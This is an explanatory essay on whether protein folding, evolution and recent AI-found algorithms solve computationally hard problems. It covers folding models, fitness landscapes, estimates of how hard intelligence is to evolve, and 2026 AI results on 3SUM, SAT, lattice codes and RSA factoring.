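Living things contain working machines that no engineer had to search for. Most small proteins fold into a working shape within seconds, although the number of possible shapes is astronomical. Evolution produced those proteins, and human brains, through mutation and selection. If protein folding or evolution solved computationally hard problems, engineers might be able to use the same processes or copy the results.

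### Levinthal's count of possible shapes

A cell builds each protein as a loose chain of amino acids, and most chains must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to work. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find this shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 links has three possible positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate, trying them all would take about 1.6 × 10²⁷ years. But small proteins fold in a few microseconds to a few seconds. Levinthal concluded that something must guide the chain towards its final shape.

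In 1998 two groups of computer scientists proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard, which does not follow from the large number of possible shapes alone. Both groups used the HP model, which the biophysicist Ken Dill introduced in the 1980s. It has only two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which mixes with it. The chain lies on a grid, with consecutive amino acids on neighbouring points. The energy falls by one unit for each pair of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not consecutive in the chain, and the task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy.

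Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved it for a flat one. Berger and Leighton started from bin packing, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether items of various sizes fit into a given number of boxes. The energy is lowest when all the H's form a solid cube, so they designed a chain whose stretches of H's stand for the items and can form that cube only if the items fit into the boxes.

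As with protein design, the proof relies on choosing the input freely. A chain that encodes a difficult packing problem is a possible molecule, but no cell needs to make it. The evidence favours the simpler explanation that proteins in cells fold quickly because they are easy cases, over the possibility that physics outperforms every known algorithm.

### Why real proteins fold quickly

In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated how much guidance a chain needs. In their model, each link has one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong position costs extra energy U. The time needed to get all N links right at once grows roughly like

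(1 + 2e^(−U/kT))ᴺ,

where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Without a penalty, the base is 3 and a chain of 100 links takes about 10²⁹ years, even if each link changes position a billion times a second. With a penalty of only 2kT, the base falls to 1.27 and the time to about one second.

This resembles the lock that displays how many digits are correct. Each link that reaches its correct position lowers the energy, so it tends to stay there. Biophysicists describe such a protein's energy as a funnel, in which most downhill routes lead to the same shape. Folding time still grows exponentially with chain length, and a single chain of 1,000 links would need about 10¹⁰⁴ steps even with the penalty. Large proteins mostly avoid this because they consist of shorter stretches, called domains, that fold largely independently.

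The model assumes that the right position for each link is favourable wherever the other links are. In a chain of randomly chosen amino acids, attractions between different parts often conflict, so many unrelated shapes have similarly low energies and the chain can get stuck in any of them. Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed in 1987 that natural proteins have unusually few of these conflicts. Aaronson thinks evolution probably selected for this, because a protein that folds unpredictably can harm the organism. He adds that if engineers built a protein to represent a hard 3-SAT puzzle, there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly or reliably as a natural one.

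Some natural proteins also need help to fold. The bacterial enzyme alpha-lytic protease folds with the aid of an extra piece of chain, which it then cuts off. Without that piece, it would take roughly 1,800 years for half of the molecules to fold.

### What AlphaFold predicts and misses

For decades, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was one of the best-known unsolved problems in biology. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted most structures nearly as accurately as laboratories could measure them. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

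AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It learned from more than 100,000 measured structures, and it compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too. Pairs that change together across thousands of species show which parts of the folded chain are close together. A chain invented to encode a packing problem would have no relatives to compare. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that natural proteins are predictable, but it does not contradict the 1998 proofs.

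Predicting a protein's shape is also not enough to predict what it does. AlphaFold 3 usually gives one fixed structure, even for a protein that moves between several. For example, its developers reported that it predicts a closed shape for certain enzymes that are open until another molecule binds to them. Newer systems such as Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) generate a range of shapes instead.

Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026) report in *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* that AI is still less successful at predicting functions, such as how well an enzyme works or whether a protein glows. Existing methods predict well whether a protein will work if it differs from a natural one by several mutations, but they become unreliable when it differs by many. An engineer would look for something new among these more distant proteins.

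### When matter settles in a poor state

Physical systems tend to lose energy, so one might use them as computers by building a system whose lowest-energy state is the answer to a hard problem. Soap films are a popular example. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects several points on a flat surface, where lines may meet at extra junctions, is NP-hard. Computer scientists have long told a story in which someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips them into soapy water, and the film supposedly forms the shortest network within seconds.

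Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor used this story to argue that P equals NP. They reasoned that soap obeys classical physics, which a computer can simulate with only a polynomial slowdown, so a computer must also be able to find the shortest network in polynomial time. By the same reasoning, if P and NP differ, soap films cannot always find the shortest network quickly.

Aaronson tested the claim that soap film always finds the shortest network, using two glass plates, liquid soap and three to seven copper rods as pegs. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but it failed more often as he added pegs. Dipping the same arrangement twice could produce two different networks, and some films left a peg unconnected. Others slowly improved for about ten seconds. He compares the film to a rock stuck in a mountain crevice, which does not roll uphill to reach a deeper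 valley. The experiment was small and informal, but it was enough to refute the claim.

Spin glasses get stuck in a similar way. In an alloy of copper with a little manganese, each manganese atom behaves like a tiny magnet. Depending on the distance between them, some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. If all three pairs in a group of three magnets favor opposite directions, no arrangement satisfies them all. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest energy of a three-dimensional grid of such magnets is NP-hard. Real spin glasses do not reach their lowest energy quickly either. After cooling, they have kept slowly rearranging for as long as experimenters have watched them.

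Matter can fail to reach its lowest-energy state even when that state is simple to describe. Silica has less energy as quartz, a crystal with a repeating pattern, than as glass. But molten silica that cools quickly becomes glass, because it stiffens before its atoms can move into that pattern. Proteins can also settle into the wrong state. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause others to misfold, leading to fatal brain diseases. Some proteins have less energy as clumped fibres than in their working shape, so a healthy cell depends on them not reaching their lowest-energy state.

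### How many proteins has life tried?

Evolution searches differently, by testing many sequences and keeping some of them. In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) argue that life may have explored nearly all of the proteins that matter. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, which makes such a search seem hopeless, but they argue that this number is misleading.

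Their upper limit assumes that the Earth's 10³⁰ bacteria each have 10⁴ genes, all different, and that every gene changes into a new one each year. Over four billion years this gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences. Their lower limit, 4 × 10²¹, assumes a billion species with a thousand genes each. They say that only one gene per species changes each year, but that would give about 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. The published figure requires all thousand genes to change each year.

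Even the upper limit covers only about one in 3 × 10⁸⁶ of the possible chains. But Dryden and colleagues argue that most of these chains are near-duplicates, because replacing one amino acid with a similar one often leaves the protein's shape and function unchanged. If five kinds of amino acid are enough and only 33 positions matter, there are about 10²³ distinct possibilities. Allowing all 20 kinds at 33 positions gives about 9 × 10⁴², still within the upper limit. Some of their other examples exceed it. For instance, three kinds of amino acid at 100 positions give 5 × 10⁴⁷ chains.

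Isakova and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring how widely related proteins have spread through possible sequences. In most protein families in bacteria and other simple-celled life, the sequences vary only as much as they would if 10 to 16 positions changed freely, although a protein may have 300 positions. They estimate that these organisms have explored a fraction of about 10⁻⁵⁶ of the sequences that could perform a given protein's function.

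The main reason is that each family started from a single ancestor. Each position has changed about once on average since the last common ancestor of all life, but in simulations by Isakova and colleagues, it took about nine changes per position to erase the influence of the starting point. Their estimate of the unexplored part is uncertain because it assumes that mutations are as likely to be harmless far from natural proteins as near them. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and makes the estimate too high.

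The two studies measure different things. Life could have found most of the basic protein shapes, as Dryden and colleagues suggest, and still have left nearly all working sequences untried. But many functions depend on exact details, and the newer study compared thousands of real protein families, so it is better evidence that evolution has left a great deal for engineers to find.

### What evolution can find in a reasonable time

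The number of trials matters less if each success makes the next one easier. Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles an aircraft from a junkyard. Aaronson replies that the expected number of tornadoes needed would grow exponentially with the number of pieces, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a polynomial number of steps. In a 1972 letter, Kurt Gödel predicted a theorem showing that the laws of physics were extremely unlikely to form a human body within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to accept this over the consensus of biologists, and notes that complexity theorists are nowhere near proving such a theorem.

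The computer scientist Leslie Valiant modelled this question exactly in *Evolvability* (2009). An organism has a rule for responding to its surroundings, and its fitness depends on how often that rule agrees with an ideal one. In each generation, selection chooses among a polynomial number of mutants using only their average performance. A behaviour is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal rule within a polynomial number of generations. Valiant proved, for example, that an organism can evolve a rule of responding only when every condition in a particular set is present, if each condition is independently present half the time.

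Other rules are easy to learn but cannot evolve in this model. Suppose the ideal rule is to respond when an odd number of certain conditions are present. An organism that gets even one of these conditions wrong agrees with the ideal rule exactly half the time, as it would by chance, so selection cannot favor a nearly correct rule over a useless one. Deliberate search can find the rule, because a person who records individual cases can turn each one into an equation and solve for the rule using slightly more cases than there are conditions.

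*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies how long evolution takes to find a new function when no intermediate sequence gives a benefit. It models a gene as a string of L letters, each of four kinds, that performs the function if enough letters match a target. A random string differs from the target in about three quarters of its letters. If the function tolerates fewer mismatches than that, random mutations usually carry the gene away from the target, and the search takes time exponential in L.

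Working gene sequences can be numerous and still be hard to find. If a gene of 1,000 letters works with up to half of them wrong, more than 10⁵³⁷ sequences succeed, but they make up only about one in 10⁶⁴ of all sequences. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes would have had about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that using many separate populations would not solve the problem if their number grew only polynomially with the gene's length. They also report that exchanging genes speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to that length.

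They also describe a process that makes the search polynomial. Suppose a cell repeatedly makes spare copies of an old gene that is k mutations from a useful new one. In a gene of L letters, a series of k random mutations produces one particular target with probability k!/(3L)ᵏ, or about one in 4.5 million for 1,000 letters and two mutations. Most copies mutate away from the target, but the cell keeps making more. For any fixed k, the number of copies needed grows polynomially with L.

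The biologist Claus Wilke rejects the importance of this result in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). The exponential times come from assuming a flat landscape, where nothing guides the search. On a smooth landscape with one peak, evolution can reach the top in time that grows only logarithmically with L. The proposed solution is that evolution succeeds when it starts near something useful, which Wilke considers close to a tautology. The criticism is fair as biology, since only measurements can show which kind of landscape real genes have. For engineering, though, the mathematics is useful because it shows how much depends on the starting point.

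*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* suggests that real organisms did meet a barrier of this kind. The average length of proteins grew along with genes in simple cells, then levelled off at about 500 amino acids when complex cells appeared. Genes kept growing, mostly by adding DNA that does not code for protein but helps control when genes are active. According to the paper, longer proteins had become too hard to find, and life moved to another kind of solution. This explanation for the measured change in lengths is an analogy with search algorithms.

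### Peaks that evolution cannot reach

Biologists usually worry that evolution will get stuck on a low local peak, but it may also keep improving without ever reaching any peak. The Chinese rings puzzle illustrates how. A player who never turns back cannot take a wrong path, but removing n rings takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹/3 moves, which is about 10¹⁹ for 64 rings.

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proves that on some NK landscapes where each gene's contribution depends on two others, every path of improving mutations from certain starting points to a peak is exponentially long. It also proves that finding any local peak on such landscapes is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for solutions that no small change can improve. Most specialists expect that some PLS problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. If so, no evolutionary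 process, known or unknown, can quickly reach a peak on all such NK landscapes.

According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), Kaznatcheev extended this work in 2019 by constructing landscapes with only one peak, which evolution cannot reach in polynomial time if the fittest available mutant always takes over. The review calls the subject underexplored and expresses hope for further work on its relevance to real landscapes. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019), by Kaznatcheev and co-authors, notes that a population that cannot reach a peak will keep evolving indefinitely.

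These results weaken any argument that nature must have found the best designs. An enzyme or an eye may be excellent and still be far from a peak, because an organism only has to do well enough against its rivals to survive. Evolving a design that is good enough is much easier than finding an optimum, just as finding a good delivery route is much easier than finding the best one.

### Copying without repeating the search

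A working example can be valuable even if nobody knows how hard it was to find, because it can show that a capability is physically possible. Philosophers and engineers call such an example an existence proof. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight is possible, and cells show that molecular machines can build other molecules from stored instructions.

Engineers also avoid the search if they can copy the example. The bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* lives in hot springs and has a DNA-copying enzyme that survives near-boiling water. The enzyme is a chain of 832 amino acids, one of about 10¹⁰⁸² possible chains of that length. Biologists avoided searching through them by transferring the enzyme's gene, about 2,500 letters long, into ordinary bacteria, which then made the enzyme. Laboratories around the world use it to multiply DNA.

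The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two defenses of this argument. One is that the problem cannot be extremely difficult if evolution solved it, and the other is that engineers could repeat evolution on a computer.

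To estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom considered simulating all the nervous systems on Earth, which contain about 10²⁵ neurons, for a billion years. Finishing in one year could require up to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The cluster assumed earlier for today's largest computers would need about 10²³ years. A computer using the Sun's entire output could finish in about ten years, even if each operation took 10,000 bit operations. Shulman and Bostrom think better methods would reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, because much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites.

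A civilisation with astronomical time could therefore repeat the evolution of brains, if the Earth's history is a fair guide to how much searching that takes.

### The planets where the search failed

Earth's history may not be a reliable guide to how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wondered how hard it was would still live on a planet where it had appeared. We would therefore observe our own existence whether evolution found intelligence easily or through extraordinary luck. If it took that much luck, repeating one planet's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and no computer could simulate enough planets to make success likely.

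Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This multiplies the odds of the theory that intelligence is easy, relative to the hard theory, by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The assumption would also make people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they initially gave that idea any chance.

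According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were random members of the set of all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so under this assumption our existence is no evidence of how hard that was. Other species still provide some evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use separately from humans, and the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Humans could have existed without intelligence developing in these other branches, so the steps from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain were probably not extremely hard.

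This evidence leaves gaps. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and their origin could have been a lucky accident that all these animals share. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by driving their closest competitors to extinction.

The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Suppose the evolution of intelligence required n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the Earth remains habitable. Among the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is about fⁿ. Humans appeared with about 1.1 billion years left in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, so f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. With hundreds of hard steps, finishing this early would be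 almost impossible.

But timing cannot show how hard any single step was. Shulman and Bostrom compare the steps to locks that a thief must open by chance within an hour. If we hear only about thieves who succeeded, a lock that usually takes a million years will seem to have opened about as quickly as one that usually takes ten hours, because both must have opened within the hour. The evidence therefore counts against a long series of lucky steps, but still allows one or two that are too unlikely for any civilisation to repeat.

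### Kosoy's claim about designing intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in *Computation complexity of AGI design* that there is a significant probability that designing a general intelligence from scratch is computationally intractable. She treated the task as a search for the program with the highest score on some measure of intelligence, and conjectured that the difficulty grows exponentially with the program's length. The finished program could still run quickly. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the similar suggestion that an efficient program able to pass for a human may exist but take exponential resources to find.

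One of Kosoy's reasons was that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, tests every program that might explain the data, and the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, even when their running time is limited. She used the selection effect to explain how evolution succeeded. She suggested that the brain has an "easy" part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a "hard" part, which appeared by enormous luck in an ape-like ancestor. Engineers would then have to copy the hard part from the human brain, and could build a superintelligence only by improving the easy part.

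This is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's timing argument, which allows at most about one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. But there is little direct evidence for it. A reader objected that chimpanzees already show many human abilities, and Kosoy replied that she was not very confident about when the hard step happened. She also accepted that exponential growth does not prevent engineers from reaching a human level if that level lies at a small enough size.

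Some proofs show that evolution cannot make every hard problem easy. Many cognitive scientists think people act sensibly in a complicated world because evolution gave them quick rules of thumb. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* shows that, in several versions of this theory, choosing the right rules is itself intractable, so the theory only moves the hard problem from the brain to evolution. But this is a worst-case result, and human evolution had to succeed in only one environment.

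Recent AI is stronger evidence against Kosoy's claim. Engineers trained large networks that can prove major mathematical theorems, and they did so without first working out how the brain does it. However, these networks learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they did benefit from something evolution had produced.

### Machines with no natural example

Many useful machines, including the jet engine and the radio, have no counterpart in nature. People developed both of these within a few decades of starting serious work on them. Evolution can reach a design only through a series of organisms that survive and reproduce, whereas engineers can build a prototype that does not work, test its parts separately and borrow ideas from unrelated machines. A technology's absence from nature is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to find.

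Nature's successes are also weak evidence that other technologies are easy. They come from searches in which the intermediate stages survived, while failed searches left nothing to examine. An eye could develop gradually because even a patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal. A machine that does nothing until hundreds of new parts work together could not develop this way, and the existence of eyes is not evidence either way about whether engineers could find it.

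Experiments can sometimes measure how rare a new solution is. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 randomly chosen amino acids, and looked for any that would attach to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They found four families that did, none related to known natural proteins, and estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ attaches to ATP. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences of that length, but those that attach to ATP were common enough for a single laboratory to find some.

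Other functions may be far rarer. Isakova and colleagues cite estimates for several protein families, in which the fraction of sequences that work ranges from one in 10¹² to one in 10¹²⁶. A laboratory could find the most common of these by random trial. For the rarest, even 10¹²⁰ random trials, one for every operation in Lloyd's estimate for the universe, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Engineers could find such a protein only by using theory, a natural relative or a partly working version to narrow the search.

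## Can AI research find faster methods for problems thought to be hard?

Testing proteins at random cannot find the rarest working ones, but a better method might. Most claims that a problem is hard assume that nobody will find a fast method. If that assumption is false, a new algorithm could solve a problem that a billion years of computing with existing methods would not. In 2026, AI systems refuted several well-known assumptions of this kind. They also proved limits that no future algorithm can overcome.

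### Why hardness is usually an assumption

Proving that a problem is hard means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have made very little progress on this for ordinary computers. One way to measure a computation is to count the logic gates in a circuit that performs it. If some problem in NP needed circuits that grow faster than any polynomial, P and NP would differ. But for about fifty years, the best lower limits on circuit size that anyone could prove for problems in NP grew only in proportion to the size of the input. In November 2026 an OpenAI model went slightly further, in a paper about something else. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the result while reading the paper. The result is that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a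 gates, for some positive a, to tell whether a list of n items contains a duplicate, which is still far from a limit that exceeds every polynomial.

P versus NP is still open in December 2026. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) treated it as open on 3 December, and added that even if P equals NP, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficient the new methods were. Experts disagree about how close an answer is. Fortnow doubted that one would come in his lifetime. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that after a run of AI proofs in November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ might not be far away. Varun Kanade of Oxford, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thinks those proofs may bring the answer nearer but that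 it will probably need new approaches.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

A yes-or-no answer to P versus NP would leave out much of what a designer wants to know. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in whether typical cases are hard as well as the worst cases.

| World | What is true there | What it means for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something nearly as good | A computer that can quickly check a design can also quickly find one |
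| Heuristica | Some cases are hard, but typical cases of every NP problem are easy | Searches almost always succeed |
| Pessiland | Typical cases of some problems are hard, but nobody can make a hard puzzle together with its answer | Some ordinary searches fail, and secure codes are impossible too |
| Minicrypt | People can make hard puzzles whose answers they know | Some ordinary searches fail, but codes with a shared secret key work |
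| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret over an open line | The same as in Minicrypt, with more kinds of code |

The boundary between Heuristica and Pessiland matters most to engineers. In Heuristica, hard cases exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it, so an engineer is unlikely to come across one by accident. In Pessiland and the two worlds after it, some problem is hard even in typical cases. But that problem may not resemble anything engineers work on, so most design searches could still be easy.

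The difference between Minicrypt and Cryptomania matters much more to cryptographers than to engineers. Minicrypt has formulas that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, like the scrambling formula for the vault's 500-bit key. Public-key codes such as RSA need more than such formulas. If AI systems broke every public-key code, we might live in Minicrypt, but that alone would not help anyone find a better engine. Most cryptographers work as if we lived in Cryptomania, though nobody has proved that we do.

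### A faster method that saves two percent

Some assumptions concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two places in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n places. Researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and inferred from this that the exponents for dozens of other problems could not be lowered either.

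*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that both assumptions were false. It gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the original algorithm, and the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The proof uses the same arguments that had suggested the problems were hard. Researchers had shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem of deciding, for each link in a network, whether it is one side of a triangle. They concluded that the triangle problem must be hard. But the same translation can be used to solve the original problems, so a faster method for the triangle problem immediately gave faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

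Triangles can be found by multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Each entry of the product counts the neighbours that two points share. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry, but the triangle problem needs only some of them. The new method adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm to skip work needed only for the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with a later, better-known algorithm and failed. The older algorithm's simpler pattern makes the skipping possible.

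The practical saving is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, or 1.022 for a trillion numbers. The cluster assumed earlier for today's largest computers would take about 1,000 seconds with the old method and 978 with the new one. The new method would halve the time only for inputs of at least about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths among a million places, the saving is 0.7%.

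A small improvement may still lead to larger ones, because it proves that the old exponent was not a fundamental limit. Earlier proofs had shown that any method that only compares simple sums of the numbers needs about n² steps to solve 3SUM. The new method first replaces the numbers with remainders after division, so those proofs do not apply to it. Researchers often get around limits on one type of algorithm in this way, by finding another type.

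### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 concern a problem that is hard in the stronger sense, but they too changed less than one might expect. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT within 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. A method that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it, but the new algorithms are slower than that for large n. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results still hold under the older hypothesis with a very small loss in the exponent, including the result for map colouring with three colours, the model for choosing compatible parts.

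The new algorithms also do not obviously help when all the pieces of a solution must connect, as the pipes of a water network must. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that natural ways of writing "these n points are connected" as a logic puzzle use about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time grows faster than n, so the advantage disappears.

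AI has already improved one of the algorithms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Claude, considers counting the solutions to a puzzle with as many conditions as variables. It lowers the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

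The episode is also a reason to be cautious about expert opinion. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, as the conditions of a puzzle get longer, methods become hardly better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. In an old talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, Ryan Williams called disbelief in it "the minority opinion" and joked that the chances of being proved wrong in his lifetime were nil. The minority was right, because the strong hypothesis implies the ordinary one, which is false. A related version for conditions of unlimited length remains open. The belief that P and NP differ is much safer than either hypothesis, because a method can be much faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

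### What AI has done to codes

Cryptography is a demanding test of whether AI can find better methods, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases and try to remove every clue an attacker could use. The clearest success so far is against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, and gives estimates of the work needed to recover a key.

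| Version of HAWK | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67-million-fold |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 × 10¹²-fold |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹-fold |

The attack still takes exponential time, and the two larger versions remain safe from today's computers. The computer around a star, however, would break HAWK-1024 in about two years with the new method. With the old method, even the roughly 2²¹¹ operations it can perform in a billion years would be far too few.

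The lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November are the reverse case, a method whose running time grows slowly with problem size but which is of no use at any realistic size. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice codes rely on the difficulty of tasks such as finding the grid point nearest a given position. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure, the family used in the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows a little faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

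The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the attack. At the sizes used in the standards, it would take much more computing than older attacks that are already impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel called the scale "galactic". The panel still expected improvements soon. Researchers who reviewed the paper said the attack needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Lloyd estimated that all the matter within the cosmic horizon could store about 2²⁹⁹ bits, so waiting longer would not make this version of the attack feasible.

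The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The day before, other US agencies had said that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for the security of codes now in use. They saw no immediate or widespread threat, but called for closer coordination between government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic concluded that the main result is "a limited signal" of possible future weaknesses in structured lattices, as quoted in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Three accompanying papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure. This fits the general rule that better algorithms exploit regularities, and it means cryptographers can sometimes make a problem hard again by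 giving up a little efficiency.

### Factoring records

The security of RSA, one of the most widely used codes, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 binary digits since 2020, then rose twice in September 2026. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* mentions the first new record, a number of 862 binary digits. Steve Weis of Anthropic then factored one of 896 digits with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports.

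These were gains in implementation. According to PostQuantum.com, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. The method was the number field sieve, whose running time is roughly

exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

for a number N. Going from 829 to 896 digits multiplies the work by about seven. The keys in common use have 2,048 digits, and factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the new record.

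In the long run, though, RSA-2048 is not much of a barrier. The formula gives about 10³⁵ steps, which would take the assumed cluster about five million years and the computer around the star much less than a second. IlSoftware.it describes a hypothetical polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number with n binary digits. RSA-2048 would take this method about 10³³ steps, or 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, so the discovery would be useless at first. But doubling the number of digits would multiply the method's work by only 1,024, while it would multiply the sieve's work by about 800 billion.

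Google's agent system Cogentic obtained a new rigorous guarantee on the running time of factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the previous best guarantee dated from 1992 and was much worse than the sieve's apparent speed. The new guarantee has the same growth rate as the sieve, but its constants are so large that it improves on the 1992 guarantee only for numbers with tens of trillions of binary digits.

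### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to search for better algorithms. The model proposes changes to a program, a separate test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the versions that score well. It therefore needs a problem in which a computer can quickly measure partial success, like the lock that displays how many digits are correct.

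AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers at this size. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for complex numbers (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). The saving grows for larger matrices, because a computer can divide them into blocks and apply the method again to each block. For matrices with 4,096 rows, six rounds of this reduce the number of multiplications by about 12% compared with Strassen's method.

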